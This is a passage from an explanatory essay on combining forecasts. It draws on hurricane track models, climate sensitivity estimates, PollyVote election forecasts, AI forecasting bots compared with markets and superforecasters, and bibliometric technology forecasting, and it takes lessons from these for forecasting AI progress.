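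The rule is less strict outside the simulator. If the calibrated forecaster's partner were also calibrated, were right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, their average would score 0.178, better than either alone. A weaker method can therefore improve the combined forecast by adding information the stronger one lacks or by tempering the stronger one's confidence.

If combining models helps mainly by tempering overconfident forecasts, rescaling one model's forecasts to make them reliable may be a simpler way to get the same benefit. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2009) tested this in *Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts*. Combining several models worked better in ideal conditions because it also improved the underlying signal. With few models and correlated errors, a rescaled single model could do about as well. The best results came from combining models first and rescaling afterwards.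 However, rescaling requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes. Someone with one confident model of AI progress and no such record can't rescale its forecasts, but can still average them with forecasts from another source.

### Hurricane tracks

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult many models and "consensus aids" that combine them. The simplest, called TVCA in the Atlantic and TVCE in the eastern Pacific, is an equal-weight average of several models' predicted positions. Another, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights models by past performance and is designed to remove their biases. The official forecast is a human judgement made after considering all of these, so it is an example of triangulation with a long public record.

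For years the consensus aids were hard to beat. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that three consensus aids had the most accurate Atlantic track forecasts over 2023 to 2025 as a whole. The best individual model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had about 5% less skill at most lead times. Skill is the improvement over a statistical forecast that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent motion.

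In 2025 the center began using AI models in its live forecasts. These models are trained on decades of past weather rather than solving the physical equations. The ensemble mean of Google DeepMind's model was competitive with the consensus forecast from the start. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), and all forecasts in a column cover the same cases.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | E. Pacific, 1 day | E. Pacific, 3 days | E. Pacific, 5 days |
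|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA (corrected consensus) | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| TVCA or TVCE (plain average) | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 26.8 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| American physics-based model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

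DeepMind's model beat the plain average at every lead time in the Atlantic, by a third at three days. In the eastern Pacific it was slightly worse for the first day and then much better. It also beat the corrected consensus at most lead times, though not at five days in the Atlantic. The five-day Atlantic comparison covers only 59 forecasts, made six hours apart for a handful of storms, so a single storm could change the order.

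The official forecast beat both consensus aids in the Atlantic at every lead time except five days, where HCCA did better. Human judgement helped here, but the forecasters had seen how the same models did on hundreds of earlier storms, and people who weigh up AI forecasts have no such experience.

The next season confirmed the result for tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, for storms up to 6 September. DeepMind's model was more accurate than every other publicly available aid across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead of the official forecast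 in mid-October. Little of this evidence came from the Atlantic, which had only ten named storms, including one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

The HCCA consensus did better on wind strength, with the lowest intensity errors in Franklin's 2026 figures, while DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecast. Skill at predicting a storm's track is little guide to skill at predicting its intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at intensity.

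### What a strong newcomer does to equal weights

The National Hurricane Center responded by adding DeepMind's model to its plain track consensus. *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, lists it as one of six equally weighted members. The model is not among HCCA's eleven listed members. *New Publication* (2026), from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University that works with the center, had reported in April that work was under way to include it in both.

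A rough calculation with the Bates and Granger formula suggests that one-sixth is too small a weight for DeepMind's model. The calculation treats the 2025 plain average as one forecast, with a typical three-day Atlantic error of 98.8 miles, and DeepMind's model as another, with 66.5. If their errors were independent, the best weight on DeepMind's model would be 69%. At a correlation of 0.5 it would be 85%, and at about 0.67 the plain average would add nothing. Giving DeepMind's model one-sixth of the weight and the plain average the rest would produce a typical error of about 83 miles, even if the errors were independent. That is 16% lower than the plain average's error but a quarter higher than the error of DeepMind's model alone.

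Hagedorn and colleagues allowed in principle for this case, in which one member is well ahead of the rest. Equal weights are a sensible default among methods of similar quality, as in the economic examples, but when a new model is much better than the others, they dilute its forecast with worse ones. Weights based on past performance don't solve the problem immediately, because a new model has no track record, and the forecaster gives it too little weight for a season or more while one builds up.

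Still, relying on DeepMind's model alone would be risky. According to NOAA workshop slides, the best-performing track model often varies from season to season, partly because the models change. The DeepMind model's lead is based on only two seasons. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in 2026 also shifted repeatedly before settling, and Franklin thought the official forecast was on the right track sooner. Forecasters at the center deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, since people planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't change sharply every six hours.

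Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida panhandle in October 2026, shows why a different kind of model is valuable. The European and American physics-based ensembles both put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Averaging the two could not have corrected an error they shared. The AI models forecast a faster storm further east, and Lowry reports that DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. But the AI models may have shared errors of their own, since the center's list shows that several of them were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, ERA5.

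A forecaster can also let the weights depend on conditions. *TaiJi* (2026) describes a system that combines machine-learning and physics-based forecasts, using the initial state of the atmosphere to decide which of five models to trust. On storms from 2020, it had a smaller track error than the equal-weight average at lead times of one day or more. Its errors in landfall position were 13% to 15% smaller at lead times of 60 to 84 hours. Like the M4 runner-up that learned which statistical models suited which series, the system needs a lot of training data. A season supplies only a few hundred storm forecasts, so the designers also trained it on maps of the surrounding weather.

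Even without better weights, disagreement among the models helps predict how far their consensus will miss. Goerss, in *Prediction of Consensus Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Error*, looked for predictors of this error using Atlantic storms from 2001 to 2003, and found that the models' average distance from their consensus was among the best. Wide disagreement among AI forecasts may likewise be a reason to trust their average less, but AI forecasters, unlike hurricane forecasters, mostly can't measure how strong this relationship is.

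### Climate sensitivity as a parallel to AI timelines

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same likely range in 2013. Researchers had produced many new estimates in the meantime, but nobody had observed a doubling that could show which were right.

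Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence under an explicit rule. The first is the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, above all changes in clouds. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4.0 extra watts per square metre. Warming stops once the planet radiates that much more to space, so

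sensitivity = extra energy trapped / extra energy lost per degree of warming

Sherwood and colleagues estimated from climate processes that the planet loses an extra 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The central value gives a sensitivity of 3.1°C. Heat loss one standard deviation higher gives 2.3°C, and one standard deviation lower gives 4.7°C. Because sensitivity is calculated by dividing by the heat loss, symmetric uncertainty about heat loss produces a long tail of high warming estimates.

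The second kind of evidence is the warming since the nineteenth century, compared with estimates of what caused it and how much heat the oceans absorbed. This makes very low sensitivities implausible. It is weaker evidence against high sensitivities, because air pollution has masked an uncertain amount of warming and the oceans have so far warmed in a pattern that may have held temperatures down.

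The third comes from ancient climates. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was roughly 5°C colder, with less carbon dioxide and much more ice. A sensitivity above 4.5°C would imply a colder ice age than the geological record suggests. A warm period about three million years ago provides a check in the other direction.

Sherwood and colleagues combined the three bodies of evidence using Bayes' rule. For each possible sensitivity, they calculated how probable each body of evidence would be if that value were true. They multiplied the three probabilities together and then by a prior, which represents what someone would believe before seeing the evidence. A sensitivity of 6°C is therefore unlikely if it strongly conflicts with what scientists know about clouds, recent warming or the ice age, even if it fits the other two.

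Multiplying evidence can produce a narrower distribution than averaging forecasts. Suppose three lines of evidence each point to 3°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. A linear pool would still have a standard deviation of 1°C, because it treats them as three opinions about which distribution is right. Multiplication treats them as separate measurements of one quantity and reduces the standard deviation to 0.58°C, which is correct only if their errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure would be 0.82°C, so assuming independence would overstate the precision.

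The researchers therefore looked for inputs that the lines of evidence shared. The energy trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide enters all three, so they varied it in all three together. Climate models provide the historical evidence's correction for the pattern of ocean warming, and they also inform the evidence on clouds. The researchers judged the remaining overlap to be small. They also repeated the calculation with lines of evidence left out and with different priors.

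| Probability that the range contains the true value | Main calculation | Widest limits across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 2.3 to 4.5°C |
| 90% | 2.3 to 4.7°C | 2.0 to 5.7°C |

The main result raised the lower end of the old range by more than a degree. All three lines of evidence are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C. For the true value to be that low, they would all have to be wrong in the same direction for unrelated reasons. The upper end is less certain because it depends more on the choice of prior. The main calculation treats all rates of heat loss as equally likely, and a prior that instead treats all sensitivities as equally likely puts more weight on high values.

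AI forecasters could borrow parts of this procedure, such as stating the combining rule, listing the inputs that methods share, and dropping each method in turn to see how the result changes. Multiplying likelihoods is harder to justify for AI forecasts. Conservation of energy connects all the climate evidence to the same physical quantity, and researchers can estimate how likely an ice-age temperature would be under each possible value. AI forecasters have no comparable theory for estimating how likely a given survey median would be if a milestone were due in 2035. Their forecasts also share inputs, so treating them as independent measurements would make the combined date look far more certain than it is.

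### How many climate models are there really?

Climate projections also come from large computer models, which dozens of research groups run under common scenarios so that the results can be compared. For years, most users averaged those results, weighting each model equally. But groups rarely write a new model from scratch. They borrow code from each other, read the same papers and adjust their models to the same observations.

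Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate Model Genealogy*, drew up a family tree of climate models using the models' output rather than their code. They measured how similar the models' patterns of temperature and rainfall were and grouped the most similar ones together. Models from the same institution ended up on neighbouring branches, as did successive versions of one model and models from different institutions that used the same atmospheric component.

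Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models and calculated that they showed the same variety as those of 7.5 to 9 fully independent models, depending on the method. By the formula for equally correlated methods in the first section, an average correlation of only about 0.09 is enough to reduce 24 models to an effective 8, so correlations too weak to notice between any two models can still remove most of the benefit of having many.

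Even this effective number of models may overstate how much averaging improves accuracy. Pennell and Reichler removed the error common to all the models before calculating the number, so that they could study the remaining differences. The number therefore doesn't reflect this shared error, which averaging leaves in place.

*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to correct for similarity between related models. A user can keep one model from each family or give near-copies less weight. Neither is straightforward, because two models may agree either because they share code or because both are right, and penalising the second kind of agreement would discard the better models. The review therefore recommends testing any weighting scheme on data that was not used to set the weights. One such test treats one model as the real world and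 checks how well the weighted combination of the others predicts its future.

### The models that ran hot

The danger of giving every climate model equal weight became clear with the models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, calculated the sensitivity of 27 of them. The values ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, and ten models exceeded 4.5°C, the top of the long-standing likely range. The average had risen from 3.3°C in the previous generation to 3.9°C. The main cause was a change in how the new models represented clouds outside the tropics, which thinned and reflected less sunlight as the simulated world warmed.

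Some of the models with the highest climate sensitivities were closely related. Two British models, HadGEM3-GC3.1 and its extension UKESM1, had sensitivities above 5°C. A plain average treats them as two separate pieces of evidence for high warming, although much of their agreement comes from shared code.

A high climate sensitivity did not by itself prove these models wrong, since their new simulation of clouds might have been more realistic. The evidence against them came from records of past climate rather than from other models. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated warming since 1981 with the thermometer record and found that the models projecting the most future warming had generally warmed too fast over that period. The highest sensitivities also conflicted with the ice-age evidence that Sherwood and colleagues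 had assembled.

The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* therefore assessed climate sensitivity from evidence about climate processes, historical warming and ancient climates, and no longer treated the spread of the models as the range of likely warming. It gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C. Its main temperature projections combined results from a simpler climate model, set to the assessed sensitivity, with model projections that researchers had adjusted to match observed warming. This reduced the influence of models that warmed too much, but researchers could still use them to study rainfall or the effects of a given amount of warming.

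Many later studies kept using the plain average, which Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) criticised in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*. They suggested leaving out models whose warming falls outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C at the point when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. Another option was to describe the world at 2°C or 3°C of warming and treat the date of reaching it as a separate question. Leaving out models requires an independent estimate of the right answer, which climate scientists obtained from observations and ancient climates. Dropping the most extreme AI forecasts requires similar outside evidence, because a forecast far from the average is not necessarily wrong.

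## Elections and world events: mixing polls, markets, models, people and AI systems

Unlike climate sensitivity, elections produce a result on a known date that anyone can compare with the forecasts. Forecasters also use several very different methods to predict the same number, so elections allow a direct test of combining methods. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues started PollyVote in 2004 to run this test on US presidential elections. It forecasts the share of the two-party popular vote that will go to the candidate of the party in the White House.

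PollyVote averages the forecasts within each method, then averages across methods, with equal weights at both steps. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Forecasts: An Application to Elections*, tested the procedure on four methods. For polls, they averaged the past week's polls and converted the average into a projected vote, based on how polls at the same stage of earlier campaigns compared with the final vote. This usually shrinks a large early lead. For betting markets, they took a seven-day average of prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders buy contracts on each party's share of the vote. The other two methods were a panel of 10 to 16 experts, mostly academics, and a set of econometric models, which typically predict the vote from the state of the economy and the president's popularity. PollyVote later added citizens' expectations, from surveys that ask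 people who they think will win rather than whom they support.

Averaging in two steps matters because some methods produce many more forecasts than others. In 2012 there were 22 econometric models and only one suitable market. A single average of those 23 forecasts would have given the market about 4% of the weight and the rest to models that resemble each other. The researchers also kept people who build their own models off the expert panel, so that the same models would not count twice.

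### Six elections

The table shows how much smaller PollyVote's average error was than each method's over the last 100 days of the campaign. A negative number means PollyVote's error was larger. The expert panel began in 2004.

| PollyVote compared with | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll projections | −26% | 30% | −3% | 51% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
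| Econometric models | 44% | 9% | 64% | 86% | −39% | 37% | 34% |
| Experts | – | – | – | 70% | 4% | 72% | 49% |
| Betting market | 27% | −32% | −19% | 24% | −30% | 74% | 7% |

PollyVote was more accurate on average than each of the four methods, but it beat all four in the same election only twice, in 2004 and 2012. Its average lead over the market depends on the 2012 election, because over the five earlier elections its error was on average 6% larger than the market's.

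Still, nobody could have known in advance when to trust the market. It was the most accurate method in 1996, 2000 and 2004 but the least accurate in 2012, when the econometric models did best. PollyVote would have been more accurate in three elections out of five than whichever method did best in the previous election, and its average error would have been about 8% smaller. It also predicted the correct popular-vote winner on 97% of the 600 days, compared with 80% for the market's daily prices.

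The people who run the project produced these results, and they had to reconstruct the forecasts for the three elections before 2004. But they chose equal weights at the start, which left them little room to pick a rule afterwards that made their results look better. A bigger worry is that the 600 days of forecasts cover only six elections, and errors on consecutive days are usually similar.

The financial crisis of mid-September 2008 permanently moved voters towards Barack Obama, but the formula for projecting polls treated much of his lead as temporary. As a result, the projections had errors 40% larger than those of a typical raw poll. PollyVote, which averages the methods, had about half the error of the projections, but the models and the market were each more accurate still.

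Elaborate weighting did not help here either. Graefe and colleagues describe a scheme that weighted six econometric models by their past accuracy and by how much each differed from the others. Across nine elections, its error was 34% smaller than the typical model's but 18% larger than that of a plain average.

### Which methods help each other

For the three elections with forecasts from all four methods, Graefe and colleagues tested every possible combination of methods. They recorded how often the forecasts fell on both sides of the result and how much averaging reduced error compared with the typical method.

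| Methods averaged | Days with bracketing | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Market and experts | 43% | 29% |
| Market and models | 60% | 28% |
| Polls and experts | 35% | 23% |
| Polls and market | 41% | 20% |
| Models and experts | 32% | 20% |
| Models and polls | 33% | 17% |
| Three methods (average of all combinations) | 61% | 37% |
| All four methods | 72% | 48% |

Combining models with polls helped least, probably because many models already use opinion polls as an input. Combining polls with the market also helped fairly little, and other research had found that market prices mostly follow the polls. Models combined better with the market, whose traders can react to a scandal or an unusual candidate that no economic variable picks up. The benefit of combining methods therefore depends on the information that goes into each one.

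Two earlier studies that Graefe and colleagues review support this. Batchelor and Dua (1995) paired up 22 forecasts of the US economy. Averaging cut the typical error by 2% for the pairs with the most similar methods and by 21% for the pairs with the most different methods. Winkler and Clemen (2004) asked each participant in an experiment to estimate the same quantity with six different strategies. Combining one estimate from each of two people was on average more accurate than combining four estimates from one person. An analyst who combines their own AI forecasts from a trend line, a compute model and intuition may therefore gain less than the use of three methods suggests, because the same person's assumptions affect all three.

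Averaging also helped more when the methods disagreed more. It gained nothing when all the methods were within one percentage point of each other, and it cut the typical error by about half when they were three to five points apart. We would expect this from the spread identity in the first section. In the hurricane forecasts, disagreement was a sign that the consensus might miss badly. The two findings are compatible, because a combined forecast can be less accurate than usual and still be a much better choice than picking one of its members.

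### 2016 and after

*The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016), written before the vote, reported that PollyVote had never predicted the wrong winner in three elections. Hillary Clinton then won the popular vote, as PollyVote had predicted, but lost the presidency in the Electoral College. The forecast covered the popular vote, while most people cared more about who would become president.

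PollyVote was also less accurate than usual in 2016. By then it combined six methods, including citizens' expectations and index models, which rate candidates on lists of attributes such as their biographies. In a 2017 chapter assessing the election's forecasts, the team reported an average error of 1.9 percentage points over the last 100 days, compared with 2.3 for the average component. Averaging lowers the absolute error only when components err in opposite directions (bracketing), so a 17% reduction implies that roughly nine-tenths of the components' total error favoured Clinton. From 2004 to 2012, the share in the same direction was closer to three-quarters.

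Polls were one source of the shared error. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) cites research that found the actual errors of polls to be about twice as large as their sampling error, which comes from interviewing a limited number of people. Averaging polls reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a bias the polls share, such as when one candidate's supporters answer the phone less often. National polls overstated the Democratic candidate's margin in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Experts and traders read those polls too, so a polling bias can spread to methods that look separate.

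Over the seven elections from 1992 to 2016, the chapter put PollyVote's average error at 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 for betting markets and 2.6 for polls. Surveys asking citizens who they expected to win came very close, at 1.2, but few people in 1992 would have chosen to rely on them alone. These surveys are also a kind of combination, because each respondent can draw on what friends and neighbours plan to do.

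### People with statistical models

PollyVote averages finished forecasts. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the US intelligence research agency IARPA asked research teams to build systems in which people and machines forecast world events together. One was SAGE, which Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues describe in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (2023). Over eight months, 1,085 users answered 398 questions on SAGE. Users could see forecasts from statistical models before giving their own. An algorithm then pooled the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent answers and to people with better records.

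The hybrid system was more accurate than a group of people who had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecast did better than those who saw only the historical data behind it. Including machine forecasts in the pool improved accuracy further.

Those two uses can conflict, because a person who starts from the machine's number will tend to share its mistakes, leaving less independent error for the later average to cancel. SAGE still came out ahead, though its result doesn't show how much better it might have done if some users had forecast without seeing that number. Statistical models also need a series of past values, which is available for a question about an exchange rate but not for one about the first AI system to do something.

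### An AI system and the market

Language models partly overcome that limit, because they can read news and reason about one-off events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model each search the news and write a forecast independently. A supervising model then looks for disagreements between them, searches further to settle these, and revises the average if it is confident in the change. A final step extremises the result, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%.

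The researchers tested several ways to combine the copies' forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.118, and a plain average of ten scored 0.114. The median and a trimmed mean scored almost the same as the average. A model asked to weigh all ten did worse, at 0.117, because it gave outliers too much weight. Asking it to pick the best one scored 0.119. The supervisor beat the average only when it could look up new facts, scoring 0.1125. This is a rare controlled test of triangulation against a fixed rule, although a model, not a person, did the judging.

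Alur and colleagues compared the system with a prediction market on 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, each forecast as of five dates. The market was clearly more accurate, scoring 0.111 against the system's 0.126 (lower is better). But a mixture of both scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone. A regression gave the market 67% of the weight and the system 33%. To score each forecast, the researchers used weights fitted to the other forecasts.

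The spread identity shows why a weaker forecast can help, and whether a plain average would have worked too. Let A be the system's Brier score, M the market's, and D the average squared gap between their two probabilities. If the system gets weight w, the mixture scores

wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

Giving the weaker forecast a small weight lowers the score whenever A − M is less than D. Equal weights beat the market whenever A − M is less than half of D. Here, the system's disadvantage, A − M, is 0.015. The best weight satisfies 1 − 2w = (A − M)/D, so a fitted weight of 0.33 implies that D is about 0.045. A plain average would then have scored about 0.107, almost as good as the fitted mixture and still better than the market.

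That value of D corresponds to a typical gap of 21 percentage points between the system and the market price, so the two did disagree. They also disagreed in a second test, where the average squared gap was 0.052 across 1,750 forecasts for markets still open in August 2025.

The 1,610 forecasts are five snapshots of 322 questions, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent forecasts would. In any test on past events, the search engine may also return articles written after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecast on every seriously affected ForecastBench question with 50%, the score worsened by only about half a per cent. On 64 live markets, where no leak was possible, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample is too small to show which is more accurate.

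Mixing forecasts did not always improve accuracy. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better), and mixing them gave 0.079. This is probably because the system had already used the market price, so mixing it in again added no new information. In another test on these questions, giving the system the price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075, even though the price alone was less accurate than the system without it.

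### Ten good bots and 274 mixed ones

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval that compares AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores in points per question, where zero means that the bots and the professionals did equally well. The ten best bots as a team scored −0.26, a gap so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). All 274 bots as a team scored −12.08, and teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. The pattern was similar in the spring contest, where scores differed little among teams of up to about ten bots and fell for larger teams.

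The pooling rule helps explain the drop. Wilson and Bash describe an earlier round in which a team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its bots' forecasts. The ten best bots make up less than 4% of the full team, so if most of the others are mediocre and make similar mistakes, the median is a mediocre bot's forecast. Many bots run on the same few language models, and Aitchison and colleagues found that even competing companies' models can make nearly identical forecasts.

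The AIA Forecaster was also slightly less accurate than the market, but it often disagreed with the market, and combining the two improved on the market price alone. The extra bots, by contrast, were much worse than the top ten and had 264 votes to their ten. Whether adding a weak member helps therefore depends on how weak it is, how different it is and how much weight it gets. A planner with one good compute model and a dozen hasty blog-post timelines shouldn't give all thirteen equal weight.

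Leaving out weak members requires a way to identify them. Metaculus can rank bots within a season because they answer hundreds of questions. But choosing a team by its score on the same questions used to judge it would overstate the team's skill. Wilson and Bash report that Metaculus fixed its selection method before seeing the round's results.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. The best bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, when the professionals were clearly ahead. By spring 2026 it scored −1.25. Weights based on the 2025 results would have given the bots far too little influence a year later, much as a hurricane consensus based on past performance undervalues a strong new model.

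The best individual forecasters in summer 2026 were still professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

### Parity on ForecastBench, and its limits

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that the leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's entry, which pools several language models, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms. The superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment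 for the difference between old and new questions, and the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much the ranking means. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Its main objection, which matters for combining forecasts, is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on some questions, and a system can score well by repeating it. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

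If a system copies the market, D in the formula above is nearly zero, so averaging the system with the market price gains almost nothing, however high the system ranks. The AIA Forecaster was clearly less accurate than the market, but averaging it with the market price helped more than averaging in a near-perfect copy would have. Anyone adding an AI system to a set of forecasts should therefore check how accurate it is when it can't see the other forecasts, and how often it differs from them.

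Most ForecastBench questions are also very different from questions about AI milestones. By design, about half are generated from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia pages. The rest come from prediction platforms. Good Judgment quotes as examples whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Such questions usually have a base rate (the frequency of similar past events), and many resolve within months.

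Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and asks how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Forecasts of AI progress are often conditional because the date of a milestone may depend on whether investment continues or governments restrict training. Only one of the alternative conditions comes true, so most of these forecasts will never be scored.

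## Publication and patent counts in technology forecasting

Bibliometric forecasters use papers and patents to forecast new technologies, which have no polls, betting markets or long records of outcomes to combine. Papers and patents often accumulate for years before anyone sells a product. Research on a technology tends to appear first in scientific journals, then in engineering publications and finally in patents, so the mix of documents suggests how far along the technology is. The growth in each count suggests how fast it is advancing.

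### From a count to a date

An analyst first chooses search terms for the technology and counts the matching documents for each year. In *Forecasting emerging technologies with the aid of science and technology databases*, Bengisu and Nekhili (2006) counted papers and patents from the previous 11 years for 20 technologies in a Turkish foresight study. The choice of terms matters a lot because a healthy field can appear to decline when researchers start using a different name for it.

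The analyst then fits an S-shaped curve, on the assumption that a field grows slowly at first, speeds up and levels off as it matures. A common choice is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here N is the total number of papers published by year t, K is the eventual ceiling on that total, b sets the speed of growth, and m is the year when N reaches half of K. The ratio of N to K measures the field's maturity.

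Early data provide very little information about the ceiling. Suppose a field has produced 1,000 papers by 2020 and 2,000 by 2023. Curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 40,000 papers can both pass through these points, but the first reaches its midpoint in 2028 and the second in 2035. Midway between 2020 and 2023, the curves differ by only about 11 papers, so no realistic data set from that period could show which is right.

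Even a correct curve of publication counts describes the number of papers, not AI capabilities. *An approach for modelling and forecasting research activity* (2017) combines text mining with time series methods to forecast the amount of research itself, so this limitation is not a problem for its purpose.

Analysts who want to forecast when a product or ability will arrive often use other methods to estimate the upper limit of growth and the link from research to results. Daim, Rueda and colleagues (2018), in a reprint of their 2006 paper, combined publication and patent data with growth curves, scenarios and analogies with other technologies. They applied the approach to three areas, which R&D Today lists as fuel cells, food safety and optical storage. In this kind of method, the growth curve turns the counts into a projection, and an older technology can suggest a limit or speed of growth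 that can't be read from the counts. Scenarios describe how the projection would change if, say, regulation tightened. The researchers also modeled how the technologies would spread using system dynamics, which simulates how the parts of a market affect each other over time.

This method mixes several techniques, but it isn't forecast combination, because the techniques feed into one another and produce a single forecast. If the analogy supplies the wrong ceiling, the curve and the scenarios will be wrong too. Averaging the curve's date with a date from experts who hadn't seen it could at least cancel some of the error.

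The winning method in the M4 competition also combined its parts into one model, but its designer had 100,000 series, while Daim and colleagues had three technologies that were still emerging. According to R&D Today's summary, the three applications helped validate the approach, though at that stage they could only show that it was workable.

Daim and Suntharasaj (2009), in *Technology diffusion*, estimated that retailers would take at least seven or eight years to adopt radio-tag scanners at the checkout. The estimate came from a Bass model, in which some buyers adopt a product independently and others copy them, with settings taken from similar products. Daim and Suntharasaj also used bibliometrics and compared the results.

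### What happened to old technology forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 technology forecasts against what happened. Quantitative methods predicted the timing of events most accurately. Expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that occurred, whether or not the timing was right.

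*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. A forecast succeeded if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so one made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A 2012 extension to 1,055 forecasts again found numerical trends more accurate than opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

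One of the researchers, Mullins, then applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. The average misses in the table leave out forecasts of events that never happened and 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

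| Method | Forecasts checked | Hit rate | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Experts | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |
| Source analysis | 8 | 13% | 4.5 years |
| Multiple methods | 7 | 100% | 2.4 years |

All seven forecasts that used multiple methods succeeded. This would happen by luck about once in 180 tries if the forecasts were independent and each was only as likely to succeed as one based on quantitative trends. They may not be independent, because all seven came from one 1983 report on agriculture by the Battelle Memorial Institute. One good assumption, or a habit of choosing easy questions, could have made them succeed together. Mullins declines to draw any conclusion from them, so whether mixed methods beat quantitative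 trends alone remains open.

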